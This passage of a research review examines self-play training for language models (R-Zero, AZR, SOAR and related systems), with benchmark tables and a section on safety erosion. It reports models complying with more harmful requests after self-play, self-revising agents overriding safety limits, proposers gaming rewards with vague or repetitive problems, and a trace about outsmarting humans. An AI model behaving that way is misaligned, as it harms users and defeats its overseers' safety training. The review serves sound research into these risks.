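| Two networks: correct labels, per cent | 71 | 56 | 49 | 42 |
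| One network: mathematics score | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| One network: correct labels, per cent | 63 | 47 | 33 | 34 |

Gemini and GPT-4o differ by 14 percentage points on the third round, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep fall.

A vote works well on easy problems because the solver makes few mistakes and its correct answers outvote them. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers and the solver votes ten times, with ties broken at random. If each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the vote is right 98 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, this falls to 73 per cent, and at 40 per cent, to 27 per cent. Real problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes, but only if the mistakes are spread across different answers.

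Wrong attempts often share the same mistake. Of ten attempts at a counting problem, for example, three might be correct, four might count the same case twice, and three might go wrong in different ways. The double-counted answer then wins the vote. The problem passes the filter and earns the proposer 0.8, and the solver's training rewards double-counting and penalises the correct method. This makes the solver more likely to repeat the mistake in the next round, and the mistake more likely to win the vote again.

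R-Zero's target makes this worse. The filter discards problems on which the solver gives the same answer nine or ten times out of ten because they teach little, but those problems have the most reliable labels, and the filter keeps the ones on which the vote is least reliable. AZR avoids this conflict because the interpreter is as accurate on problems that the solver gets right half the time as on easy ones.

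We would expect the drop in the fourth round if bad labels were building up, though the solver still scored about four points higher than before self-play. Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause, because models of different sizes began to decline at very different levels of label accuracy. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after the first round, when 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49 per cent were correct. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its own biases. But the comparison doesn't rule out bad labels, since fewer of them might be enough to harm a smaller model. A better test would repeat the later rounds with the same problems and corrected labels to see whether the decline disappeared.

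Qwen models can improve even with spurious rewards, as Wingard pointed out in connection with AZR. This may partly explain why the solver improved even though half its labels were wrong.

*Learning What to Practice* introduces DiagEvo, which keeps R-Zero's proposer reward but drops a problem if the two most common answers have similar numbers of votes. This filter would probably remove the counting problem, where the vote was four to three. With DiagEvo, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.3 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero. The filter accounts for only part of this gain, because DiagEvo also uses a separate model to record the solver's recurring mistakes and steer new problems towards them. Checking the margin of a vote cannot catch a mistake that most of the attempts share.

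### One network or two

The single-network version did worse throughout. Its score peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate in every round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

This result also bears on whether self-play could create a general drive. In the standard version of R-Zero, as with Alice and Bob, the proposer's reward never changes the solver's weights, though the solver could still learn bad habits from the problems. If using two networks also gives better results, developers have a practical reason to choose the design that looks safer, but this comparison covers only one model.

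*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as R-Zero, describes a similar method that uses one network for both roles. The only input is a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 if they all agree or all differ, so a problem on which two answers match earns as much as one on which half do. Chen and colleagues decided against using the proposer's own answer as the key, because both roles come from the same model and neither is more trustworthy. For programming, where checking a solution is easier than writing one, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0 to 60.0 per cent on linear equations. However, a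 comparison run that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 55.3 per cent on the equations, so most of that gain didn't depend on the vote. The arithmetic problems got harder, from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps, though part of the added difficulty is that the division in the second doesn't come out even.

### New judges and new problems in 2026

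A vote requires answers that a program can compare. Two essays on the same subject will never match word for word, so R-Zero can't train a model to write essays or plans. Researchers in 2026 tried to extend self-play to such tasks, or to remove the vote, by changing what marks the answers or where the problems come from.

*J-Zero* adds a third model, a judge that scores each response and trains alongside the other two. To train the judge without relying on its own opinions, *J-Zero* uses pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer is matched with one from the proposer, which has not been trained to answer. In others, an answer that the solver built up from smaller subtasks is matched with one it wrote in a single attempt. Over ten rounds, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on open-ended tasks rose from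 9.6 to 20.8 and was still rising at the end. With a frozen judge, it levelled off after about three rounds and finished at 16.4.

The assumption behind the pairs was not always correct. When an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the responses in the first round, it preferred the answer built from subtasks only 21 per cent of the time. That figure was above 50 per cent from the fourth round on and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. The judge in *J-Zero* also starts as a reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data, an advantage that the "zero data" label obscures.

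*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) bases each task on a document instead. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task about it, such as a long question or a request for a plan. The solver doesn't see the article and has to find the information with a search tool. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the article, writes criteria for a good answer, and marks the solver's responses against them. The proposer's reward is highest when the average mark is one half.

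Before a task can earn that reward, the judge checks that it is based on the article and refers clearly to things the solver can look up. When Kwan and colleagues removed these checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article. A vague request can easily get a middling mark, because almost any sensible answer meets some of the criteria and misses others. Without the checks, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 37.7 to 37.4 after three rounds of training, while the full system reached 43.1.

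Bailey and colleagues found that their conjecturer learned to write long chains of "or" statements. They think they saw such degradation only because their runs were longer than earlier ones. In SCOPE, three rounds of 20 steps for each role were enough to produce it. Open-ended tasks may speed up the degradation, since a proposer can get a middling score by being vague, without making the task difficult.

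Yu, Chen and Tan gave the proposer much less freedom in their system, LURE. The proposer chooses how difficult a task should be, and a conventional program generates the task and checks the answer. The tasks are logic puzzles, instructions with several constraints, and multi-step questions about relationships in a computer-generated population. The proposer's reward again peaks at a 50 per cent solve rate. The solver gets partial credit for progress, so it can learn from a task even if every attempt fails.

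A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 25.0 per cent of the questions about relationships before either kind of training, 50.8 per cent after R-Zero and 65.8 per cent after LURE. Its score for following instructions fell from 63.0 to 61.2 per cent. LURE avoids bad labels and vague tasks, but only because people wrote the programs that generate the problems. Its proposer can make a logic puzzle bigger, for example, but can't invent a new kind.

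### How large the models are

All of these experiments used small models. Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues and *J-Zero* used models with up to 8 billion, and Yu, Chen and Tan used models with up to 9 billion. The 14-billion-parameter version of AZR, which Zhao and colleagues trained in 2025, is larger than any of them. Even larger models may have been trained on their own problems, since researchers have also used self-play for software engineering, and companies don't publish everything they try.

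Some of these systems use bigger models, but only as helpers whose weights stay fixed. Kwan and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter judge, and one version of DiagEvo used a 235-billion-parameter model to diagnose the solver's mistakes. *J-Zero* attributes its small solvers to limited computing power and lists larger models and models already trained to reason at length as untested. A drive that appeared only in much more capable models would not have shown up in any of these experiments.

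## SOAR and reward for measured progress

The Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero reward the proposer for problems of a suitable difficulty, on the assumption that the solver will learn from them. In January 2026, Sundaram and colleagues published SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), which instead measures how much copies of the solver improve on a fixed collection of hard problems and bases the proposer's reward on that improvement. They call the proposer the teacher and the solver the student.

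The researchers designed SOAR for a model that is stuck because it fails every problem it is supposed to learn from. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained as an assistant, attempt each problem in three competition mathematics benchmarks 128 times, and kept only the problems it failed every time. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, which they split evenly between training and testing. They took the MATH problems only from the benchmark's official test questions because the model's scores, 60 per cent on the official training questions and 37 per cent on the test questions, suggested that it had seen some of the training questions before.

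### The two loops

SOAR has an outer loop that trains the teacher and an inner loop that trains students. In each step of the outer loop, the teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and the program divides them into four sets of 64. The teacher always gets the same prompt, which lists seven topics, such as algebra and geometry, and calls for an "original, challenging" problem that takes at least two or three steps to solve. The prompt contains none of the hard problems and nothing about the student, so the reward is the teacher's only way to learn what the student needs. When Sundaram and colleagues included example problems in early trials, the teacher often copied them.

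No verifier checks the teacher's answers. The program rejects badly formatted responses and otherwise treats the teacher's answer as correct.

In the inner loop, a copy of the student trains on one set for 10 steps, with eight problems in each step. The copy then attempts 64 real hard problems, drawn at random from the training half of the collection. The reward for a set X is:

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before training

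If the student could solve one of the 64 hard problems before training and two afterwards, the reward is 2/64 − 1/64, or about 0.016. A difference this small could easily be luck, so the program trains four copies of the student on each set and averages their gains. Each update of the teacher uses four sets, which takes 16 short training runs. All 64 problems in a set receive the same reward, so a useless problem gets as much credit as a good one.

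The update computes each set's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other three sets from its own. If the four gains are 2, 1, 0 and −1 percentage points, the advantages are about +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. The teacher then becomes more likely to write problems like those in the first two sets.

The program then discards the trained copies and starts the next step from the same student. If it always did this, the teacher would only learn to help a student at that starting level. So when the average gain over three steps exceeds 1 percentage point, which is less than one extra problem in 64, the program makes a trained copy the new starting student. It takes the problem set with the highest reward and, from the copies trained on it, picks one with a middling gain, because the largest gain may be partly luck. It also saves the set. Over a full run, the saved sets contain between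 128 and 256 problems in total.

A promotion makes the teacher's job harder, because the new student gains less from problems that helped the old one. In one run on HARP, the reward climbed until a promotion at about step 27, dropped, and then climbed again until a second promotion at about step 86.

### Results on hard problems

Sundaram and colleagues tested the saved problems by training fresh students on them together with the hard training problems. The table shows pass@32 on the held-out hard problems, in per cent.

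| Student's training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's saved problems | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 or 12.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Hard problems and 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

Training with the saved problems raised scores by 9.3 points on MATH and, before rounding, 4.2 on HARP, compared with training on the hard problems alone. On OlympiadBench, which no teacher had trained for, the problems saved from MATH runs added 3.7 points and those from HARP runs added 5.1. Results varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for the MATH score of 18.9.

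Extra practice explains only part of the gain. When Sundaram and colleagues gave the student four times as many attempts at each hard problem, its MATH score rose only to 12.4. The easier problems seem to have prepared the student for the hard ones. On MATH, the fresh student practised on the saved problems for 64 steps before moving to the hard ones, and it kept improving after the switch. Chae and colleagues' mathematical argument leaves out this kind of indirect effect.

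However, the student may have learned to solve only problems that it could already solve occasionally. The starting model failed each of these problems 128 times, yet solved 7.5 per cent of the MATH ones when given 32 new attempts at each. Both results are consistent with a success rate of one in 400. At that rate, the model would fail a problem 128 times in a row about 73 per cent of the time, and solve it within 32 new attempts about 8 per cent of the time. SOAR made rare successes more common, which was enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to start working.

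On MATH, training on 128 randomly chosen human-written problems worked better than training on SOAR's, and it needed no teacher. On HARP, SOAR's problems did about as well as those 128 and better than 128 taken from HARP itself, which raised the score only to 8.7. SOAR would therefore be most useful in subjects where nobody has already written easier exercises.

### Measured progress or learnability?

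Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers with a learnability reward in place of the measured gain. They calculated the reward with AZR's formula, using 32 attempts at each problem, and averaged it over each set of 64 problems. They then gave 128 problems from each trained teacher to fresh students.

Students did better on MATH when their teachers were trained on measured progress, with a pass@32 of 19.1 compared with 14.1 for students of the learnability teachers. On HARP the scores were 11.2 and 9.6. On OlympiadBench, students whose teachers were trained on progress in MATH did no better than students of the learnability teachers (9.0 against 9.1), while those whose teachers were trained on progress in HARP scored 11.1.

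The learnability teachers were also less reliable. One of the three wrote problems that produced little or no progress on any of the benchmarks, although some of the others were very effective. By contrast, students of different progress-trained teachers followed similar learning curves.

The problems also differed. Sundaram and colleagues measured their diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. For example, 128 identical problems would score 1, and 128 completely unrelated ones would score 128. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each problem made sense and whether the teacher's answer was right.

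| Source of problems | Diversity | Well-posed, per cent | Correct answer, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.91 | 53.6 | 23.2 |
| Teachers trained on measured progress | 31.99 (MATH), 34.66 (HARP) | 70.0 | 36.5 |
| SOAR's saved problems | 28.33 | 64.6 | 32.8 |
| Teachers trained on learnability | 10.82 | 63.5 | 55.5 |

The learnability teachers lost about 70 per cent of their original diversity as their reward rose. The formula allows this because it scores each problem separately and takes the average, so 64 near-copies of one suitable problem earn as much as 64 different ones. A reward for measured progress depends instead on how the student does on a varied sample of real problems, where practising one exercise 64 times is unlikely to help much.

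The comparison is weaker evidence against AZR and R-Zero than it may seem. AZR rewards each problem separately and checks the answers with an interpreter, and R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition. The learnability teachers had none of these safeguards. They also learned only from how the student did on the problems they wrote, whereas the other teachers' rewards depended on hundreds of real problems with human-checked answers. That extra information may explain part of the difference. Another comparison could test this by giving a learnability teacher some other link to the real problems.

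Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) tried such a link for programming in *GASP*. They kept a learnability reward but showed the proposer a hard problem that the model had failed in 100 attempts at every stage of ordinary training. The proposer first writes an easier version, then a harder version of that, without seeing the original again. This raised pass@20 on LiveCodeBench by 2.5 per cent over AZR, and the solver eventually solved some of the hard problems that no comparison system could. Unlike SOAR's teacher, the proposer gets no direct reward for progress on the hard problems. Jana and colleagues note that SOAR's reward can be sparse or noisy when target problems are extremely hard.

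### Useful problems with wrong answers

SOAR saved the problems that had helped students enough for a promotion, but only 32.8 per cent of them had correct answers. One problem is to find the area of a path 1 metre wide around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, and its listed answer, 50 square metres, is correct. Another is to find x in "x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y²". Its listed answer is 3, although a single equation with two unknowns doesn't determine x.

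Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that is stuck, the structure and content of a question matter more than a correct answer. This is plausible, since a model can practice algebra on a sensible question even if the answer key is wrong. The student also earned a small reward for putting any answer in the required format, so problems with wrong keys still had some use. But students trained on hard problems alone earned the same formatting reward, so it can't explain the advantage over them.

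The evidence that correctness matters little is weaker. The learnability teachers had more correct answers and worse results, but their problems were also far more repetitive, which may have cancelled out the benefit of better answers. The reward may have caused their higher accuracy, since it is zero when the student never gives the teacher's answer, and wrong answers are usually harder to match. A better experiment would be to correct the answers to SOAR's saved problems and train new students on them.

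### The cost of measuring progress

Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. That is 16 to 20 times the compute needed to train one fresh student, and the model was already small by 2026 standards. A run of 200 steps includes 3,200 short student trainings. In a later talk, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram reported that new results with 8-billion-parameter models showed the same trends, and again named the compute required as a limitation.

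Two later systems use gradients to estimate progress without training any copies. A gradient gives the direction to move a network's weights to improve its performance on a given problem. If the direction for a proposed problem is close to the direction for a set of target problems, practice on the proposed problem should help with the targets. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

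The Lean conjecturer that learned to restate its source theorem was trained with a reward of this kind. For programming, *CompassPlay* avoided this copying by keeping the target problems out of the proposer's prompt. It added the cosine reward to AZR, with 32 mathematics problems and their worked solutions as the target. Over three runs with each reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine reward raised the average score by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics compared with AZR's own reward. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 in mathematics, about the same as the 47.7 with AZR's reward and below the 50.4 with the cosine reward. This suggests that training the proposer can help more than it did in the original AZR experiments if the reward is closer to actual progress.

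*CompassPlay* also includes an attempt to reproduce SOAR on the same coding tasks. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for 200 steps of the cosine method, and the model finished worse at both coding and mathematics than it started. But this was one run, and it departed from the published method in five ways. It was also very short, given that the first promotion in the HARP run that Sundaram and colleagues describe came only at about step 27.

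*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar estimate to questions written from science textbooks. The proposer and solver were separate copies of a model, and the target was a set of 800 science questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average on mathematics and physics benchmarks rose from 26.1 to 31.5, compared with 28.5 for R-Zero and 30.3 for AZR. The general reasoning score rose from 34.4 to 40.6, also higher than both. With only 100 or 200 target questions, the 4-billion-parameter version did worse than it did with a proposer that never changed, and with all 800 it did only 0.4 points better.

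In INFUSER, the proposer's average reward fell almost to zero within about 20 rounds, although the solver kept improving. Chen and colleagues traced this to the solver's progress. Once the solver had trained on questions that addressed a weakness, similar questions became less useful. When they froze the solver, the reward rose steadily. For the same reason, SOAR's reward drops after a promotion. A low reward in such a system can therefore mean that the proposer is keeping up with an improving solver.

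Rewarding measured progress can still encourage the wrong behaviour if the measure is poor. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutoring models rewarded for how much a simulated student learns, and finds that the choice of measure determined whether the reward favoured teaching the student or just giving it the answers. SOAR's teacher never saw the hard problems, so it had no direct way to give their answers away.

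### Easier problems and a separate skill

Two of SOAR's results are relevant to whether this kind of training produces a general drive. The first is that the useful problems were often easy. The prompt was always to write a challenging problem, yet the saved ones include the garden path and the probability of drawing a blue or green item from a bag. As the student improved, the questions shifted towards shorter, more technical algebra and calculus, but they stayed much easier than the problems the student was supposed to learn to solve. Sundaram and colleagues print only a handful of examples, so we don't know how typical these are.

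Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in INFUSER's questions. They gave questions from different stages of training to two fixed models, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen and the much stronger GPT-5.4. Over the first 30 rounds, Qwen's accuracy fell, so the questions were getting harder for it. Over the next 60 rounds, both models' accuracy rose, but GPT-5.4's rose faster, and the gap between them grew from 11.9 to 13.6 points. The later questions seem to have been clearer, with more reliable answers, rather than simply harder.

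A reward for progress therefore favours problems that suit the student, which aren't always hard. In SOAR, this sometimes meant that the teacher ignored the prompt's request for a challenge. If the teacher had favoured hard problems regardless of their effect, it would have written problems that the student couldn't solve or learn from, and its reward would have fallen.

Second, Sundaram and colleagues found that the trained teacher did no better than the original model at solving the held-out hard problems from MATH. After training, the problems it wrote contained slightly more arithmetic errors (29.0 per cent, up from 23.7) but were less often ambiguous. The original model could already write some useful exercises, and training made it do so more reliably without improving its mathematics.

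Sundaram and colleagues therefore describe writing a curriculum and solving its target problems as separate abilities. The experiment supports this in one direction, since learning to teach better didn't make the model better at solving, but it involved only one small model and one test. The separation is also partly a result of the design, because the teacher had its own weights and received no reward for solving problems. In AZR, where both roles update one network, solving improves alongside proposing because the network trains on both.

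SOAR's teacher earned its reward when another copy of the model became more capable, and its own mathematical ability did not change. The training would not have rewarded the teacher for acting on any general drive to become more capable itself. A drive to make other models more capable would fit the reward better, but Sundaram and colleagues tested the teacher only on writing and solving mathematics problems, so their results can't show whether it had such a drive.

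## Safety tests before and after self-play

Nearly all tests of self-play models so far have measured skill at mathematics or coding, or the difficulty of the problems the models wrote. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such models still avoid giving harmful answers. They compared each of four released AZR models with its starting model. The AZR models had 7 or 14 billion parameters, and two were trained from ordinary Qwen2.5 and two from its coder version. All four did worse than their starting models on every safety test. The researchers call unintended harm from self-improvement "misevolution".

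### The scores

HarmBench consists of 400 harmful requests, which Shao and colleagues gave to the models without trying to trick them. A classifier marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the safe rate is the share marked safe. SALAD-Bench works the same way with about 21,300 questions. HEx-PHI has 300 instructions that break company usage policies. GPT-4.1 rates each response from 1, for refusing, to 5, for complying fully, and any rating below 5 counts as safe. RedCode-Gen consists of 160 requests for malicious programs, and its score is the share that the model clearly refuses. Only the coder models were tested on RedCode-Gen.

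All the figures are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Starting model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | HEx-PHI | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | 59.0 → 56.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | 70.3 → 58.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

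Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. For example, the 2.7-point drop on HEx-PHI comes from only eight of the 300 instructions. But SALAD-Bench has so many questions that chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 5.7 points or more, and all 14 comparisons show a drop.

The largest drop was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and one afterwards. However, irrelevant or broken code also counts as a failure to refuse, so the model didn't necessarily write 49 more working malicious programs. AZR's rewards could explain the drop, since a refusal never earns a reward in either role.

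The safe rates have a similar weakness, because HEx-PHI still counts a response as safe if it tries to help with something harmful but does so incompletely. Base models often ramble or miss the point of a request, and self-play may have made them better at following instructions. If so, the safe rate could fall even if the model was no more willing to help with harmful requests. Counting explicit refusals separately on all the tests would help to distinguish a change in willingness from a change in ability.

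Shao and colleagues also ran AZR's training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models, scoring each on HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate trended down in both runs, so the decline in the released models probably wasn't just due to an unlucky final version. The researchers conclude that safety eroded gradually, but they plot smoothed curves, which would make even a sudden drop look gradual.

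### Would human-written problems do the same?

The study has no control model trained by ordinary RLVR on human-written problems, so we can't tell whether self-play caused the decline or whether any long training on a narrow task would have done the same.

Shao and colleagues ran a related test on the smaller coder model. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the problems that the coder model had solved correctly during self-play, along with the solutions. This copy received no reward for writing hard problems, yet its HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, lower than the self-play model's 63.5. The researchers examined the training data and found nothing harmful in it. They suggest that the pressure to optimise for a task may be the main cause. This explanation is vague, but the test shows that safety can decline without a proposer reward.

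The same paper also reports on SEAgent, a model that learns to operate a computer. A separate curriculum generator sets the tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves, so the agent is trained only to carry them out. On 140 test cases, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent.

In contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary RLVR maintained or improved safety across five sets of harmful prompts. It tested Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics or coding problems from existing collections, including one that started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model as AZR. But the two studies used different safety tests and training methods, so these results can't replace a control experiment.

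Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why RLVR should preserve safety. It assumes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which AZR leaves out. They treat a model as choosing among possible lines of response. Each line has a chance g of earning the reward and a chance s of being safe, and β is the strength of the penalty. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each line by a weight w and then rescales:

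w = exp(g/β)

change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / average of w

The covariance Cov(s, w) measures whether safer lines tend to get higher or lower weights. If the reward is zero outside the training task, no response to a harmful request gets a reward. Then g is 0 and w is 1 for every line, so the covariance is zero and the model's safety doesn't change.

This argument, like Chae and colleagues' argument about the limits of self-play, doesn't account for shared weights. The model uses the same weights to solve code puzzles and to respond to harmful requests, so practice on the puzzles could also change those responses. The theory therefore can't settle the question without measurements.

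A proper control would keep AZR's starting models, update rule and number of steps but use human-written coding problems. Adding a version of AZR that trains only the solver would show whether the proposer reward makes any difference.

### Models with more safety to lose

The models that Shao and colleagues tested had relatively little safety training to lose. They started as pretrained models, and developers usually teach refusal later, when they turn a model into an assistant. Before self-play, the four models gave unsafe responses to about 30 to 36 per cent of the HarmBench requests.

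Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small assistant models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families for 500 steps each with AZR's method and, separately, with another self-training method called EVOL-RL. The models initially refused 96 to 99 per cent of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and ended at around 70 to 75 per cent. Self-play can therefore weaken refusals that developers deliberately trained, and these drops were larger than the AZR models' drops on HarmBench.

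As Liu, Fu and Ho describe it, EVOL-RL applies GRPO to the model's answers and has no separate reward for writing problems. Refusals still fell to a similar level with both methods, which is further evidence that the proposer reward isn't the main cause of the drop.

The researchers then identified a set of internal features that affect refusal, less than 2 per cent of the total, and added a penalty for changing them during training. This preserved much more of the models' safety with little loss of capability. The decline in safety therefore seems to be a side effect of training that developers can reduce while keeping most of the improvement in reasoning.

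### Harm from harmless experience

Refusals can also weaken without any change to the network's weights. Some agents improve by keeping notes on past tasks and reading them before new ones. Shao and colleagues let Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, build up notes over three rounds of software tasks. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent when those notes were in its prompt.

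Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built AZR, investigated why in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected notes only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. All seven models then carried out harmful requests more often. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

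The researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length to check whether longer prompts were the cause. The rates went back to 38 and 17 per cent, so the content of the notes was responsible. In the cases they read where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the notes mostly described how to carry out a task and encouraged the agent to act. Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem, but they also made the agents refuse harmless tasks.

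Something similar may happen in AZR, where the model is rewarded thousands of times for completing tasks and never for declining them. This is only an analogy, since reading notes and updating weights work differently. The analogy would apply equally to ordinary RLVR, which also rewards only completed tasks.

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise the misevolution study for not showing that self-improvement caused the failures. Their benchmark pairs each agent that can revise its own instructions, memory or tools with a copy that can't. Both work as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and other records. The agents that revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. A judge model also had to trace each of these failures to an earlier revision.

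The unchanged agent's zero failures are misleading, because the researchers searched for tests that it would pass and the revised agent would fail. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests tried during the search. The revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24 per cent). Even this may exaggerate the gap, since the search kept rewriting tests to make the revised agents fail. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent typical use, and that they compare whole agents rather than isolating the effect of one revision.

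SEABench therefore provides better evidence of causation than the misevolution study, but for a different kind of self-improvement. None of its agents had their weights updated or were rewarded for writing problems.

### Weaker refusal or a new aim?

In the tests of AZR, the harmful aim always comes from the user. A model that complies with more harmful requests has become more obedient, which is dangerous but isn't evidence that it has goals of its own. Shao and colleagues didn't test the AZR models for a general drive that appears without a user asking for it. They also didn't test the Llama model that wrote the trace about outsmarting humans.

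The researchers tried to repair the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model by training it on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen to teach safer behaviour. Its HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, recovering most of the 4.5 points it had lost. We would expect this if self-play had weakened a habit of refusing. But the gain is only 13 requests, and HarmBench wouldn't detect a new aim either before or after the repair.

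SEABench comes closer to testing unprompted behaviour because its agents can cause harm during ordinary tasks. The failures that Das and colleagues describe mostly come from applying useful shortcuts too widely. One agent built a tool that removed private details only if asked to, when it should have removed them by default. In 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5, the model overrode a safety limit in 20.8 per cent of traces from unchanged agents and 39.2 per cent of traces from revised ones. The trace labels cover issues such as missing evidence, sensitive information and permission. They could show that an agent had become less careful, but they weren't designed to detect a drive for power or capability.

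### Self-play that trains safety

Self-play can also make a model safer if the reward is for safety. In *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, a second tries to respond safely, and a third judges the result. The second model earns 1 for a safe and helpful response, 0 for a simple refusal and −1 for an unsafe response. After 10 rounds, harmful prompts on one benchmark succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 4.4 per cent of the time, down from 13.9 per cent. The model's scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed.

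*TriPlay-RL*'s results are good evidence against the claim that self-play always makes models less safe. They don't help a system like AZR, whose reward depends only on code puzzles, unless developers add safety training. *TriPlay-RL* also relies on human judgement about what is harmful, starting with the 200 requests it takes from HarmBench.

*TriPlay-RL* keeps its roles in separate models, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, rewarded a single network both for provoking harmful responses and for avoiding them, much as AZR uses one network to propose and solve problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way gave harmful responses to no more than 3 per cent of prompts in each of six kinds of test, far fewer than before the training. A network can therefore learn to write harmful prompts as an attacker without becoming less safe as a defender. The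 tests covered only its responses to attacks, so they don't show whether it would write harmful prompts unasked.

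## What each reward pays for

The safety tests suggest that the proposer's reward is not the main cause of weaker refusals. The reward still sounds more like a drive for self-improvement than any other part of these systems, because papers describe it in terms of learnability, learning potential or progress. The formulas behind those terms differ considerably. One way to compare them is to ask what problems a proposer would write if training maximized its reward. No trained model reaches that maximum, but the answer shows what kind of problems each reward favors.

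### The rewards side by side

| System | What the reward measures | When | Whose performance | What would score highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | How improbable the network rated the steps of a proof it found | After a successful proof search | The same network, as prover | True statements whose proofs need steps the network rates as unlikely |
| STP | Whether 1 to 8 of 32 proof attempts succeed | Before the prover trains on the conjecture | The same model, as prover | Any conjecture in that range that passes the other filters |
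| AZR | Share of eight answers that are correct | Before the weights change | The same network, as solver | Valid puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time |
| R-Zero | Share of ten answers that agree | While the solver is fixed | A separate solver | Differently worded questions on which half the answers agree |
| SOAR | Gain in accuracy on 64 real problems | Before and after 10 training steps | Copies of a separate student | Sets of problems that raise the student's score on that collection |

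Only SOAR compares the solver at two points in time. The other systems take one reading of how hard a problem is now.

STP's rule is the least demanding, since a conjecture proved once in 32 attempts gets the same reward as one proved eight times. The conjecturer gets no extra reward for making a qualifying conjecture harder.

R-Zero rewards some problems that its solver never practises on. A question on which two or eight of the ten answers agree earns 0.4 before the repetition penalty, but the filter drops it from the solver's training set. The agreement score on its own rewards many problems that teach little, so the filter and the penalty matter a great deal. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8, only about a point above its score after practice on an untrained proposer's problems. Removing the filter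 lowered the average to 47.4 and cut the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7, close to the model's 26.3 before self-play.

### Two problems, eight attempts each

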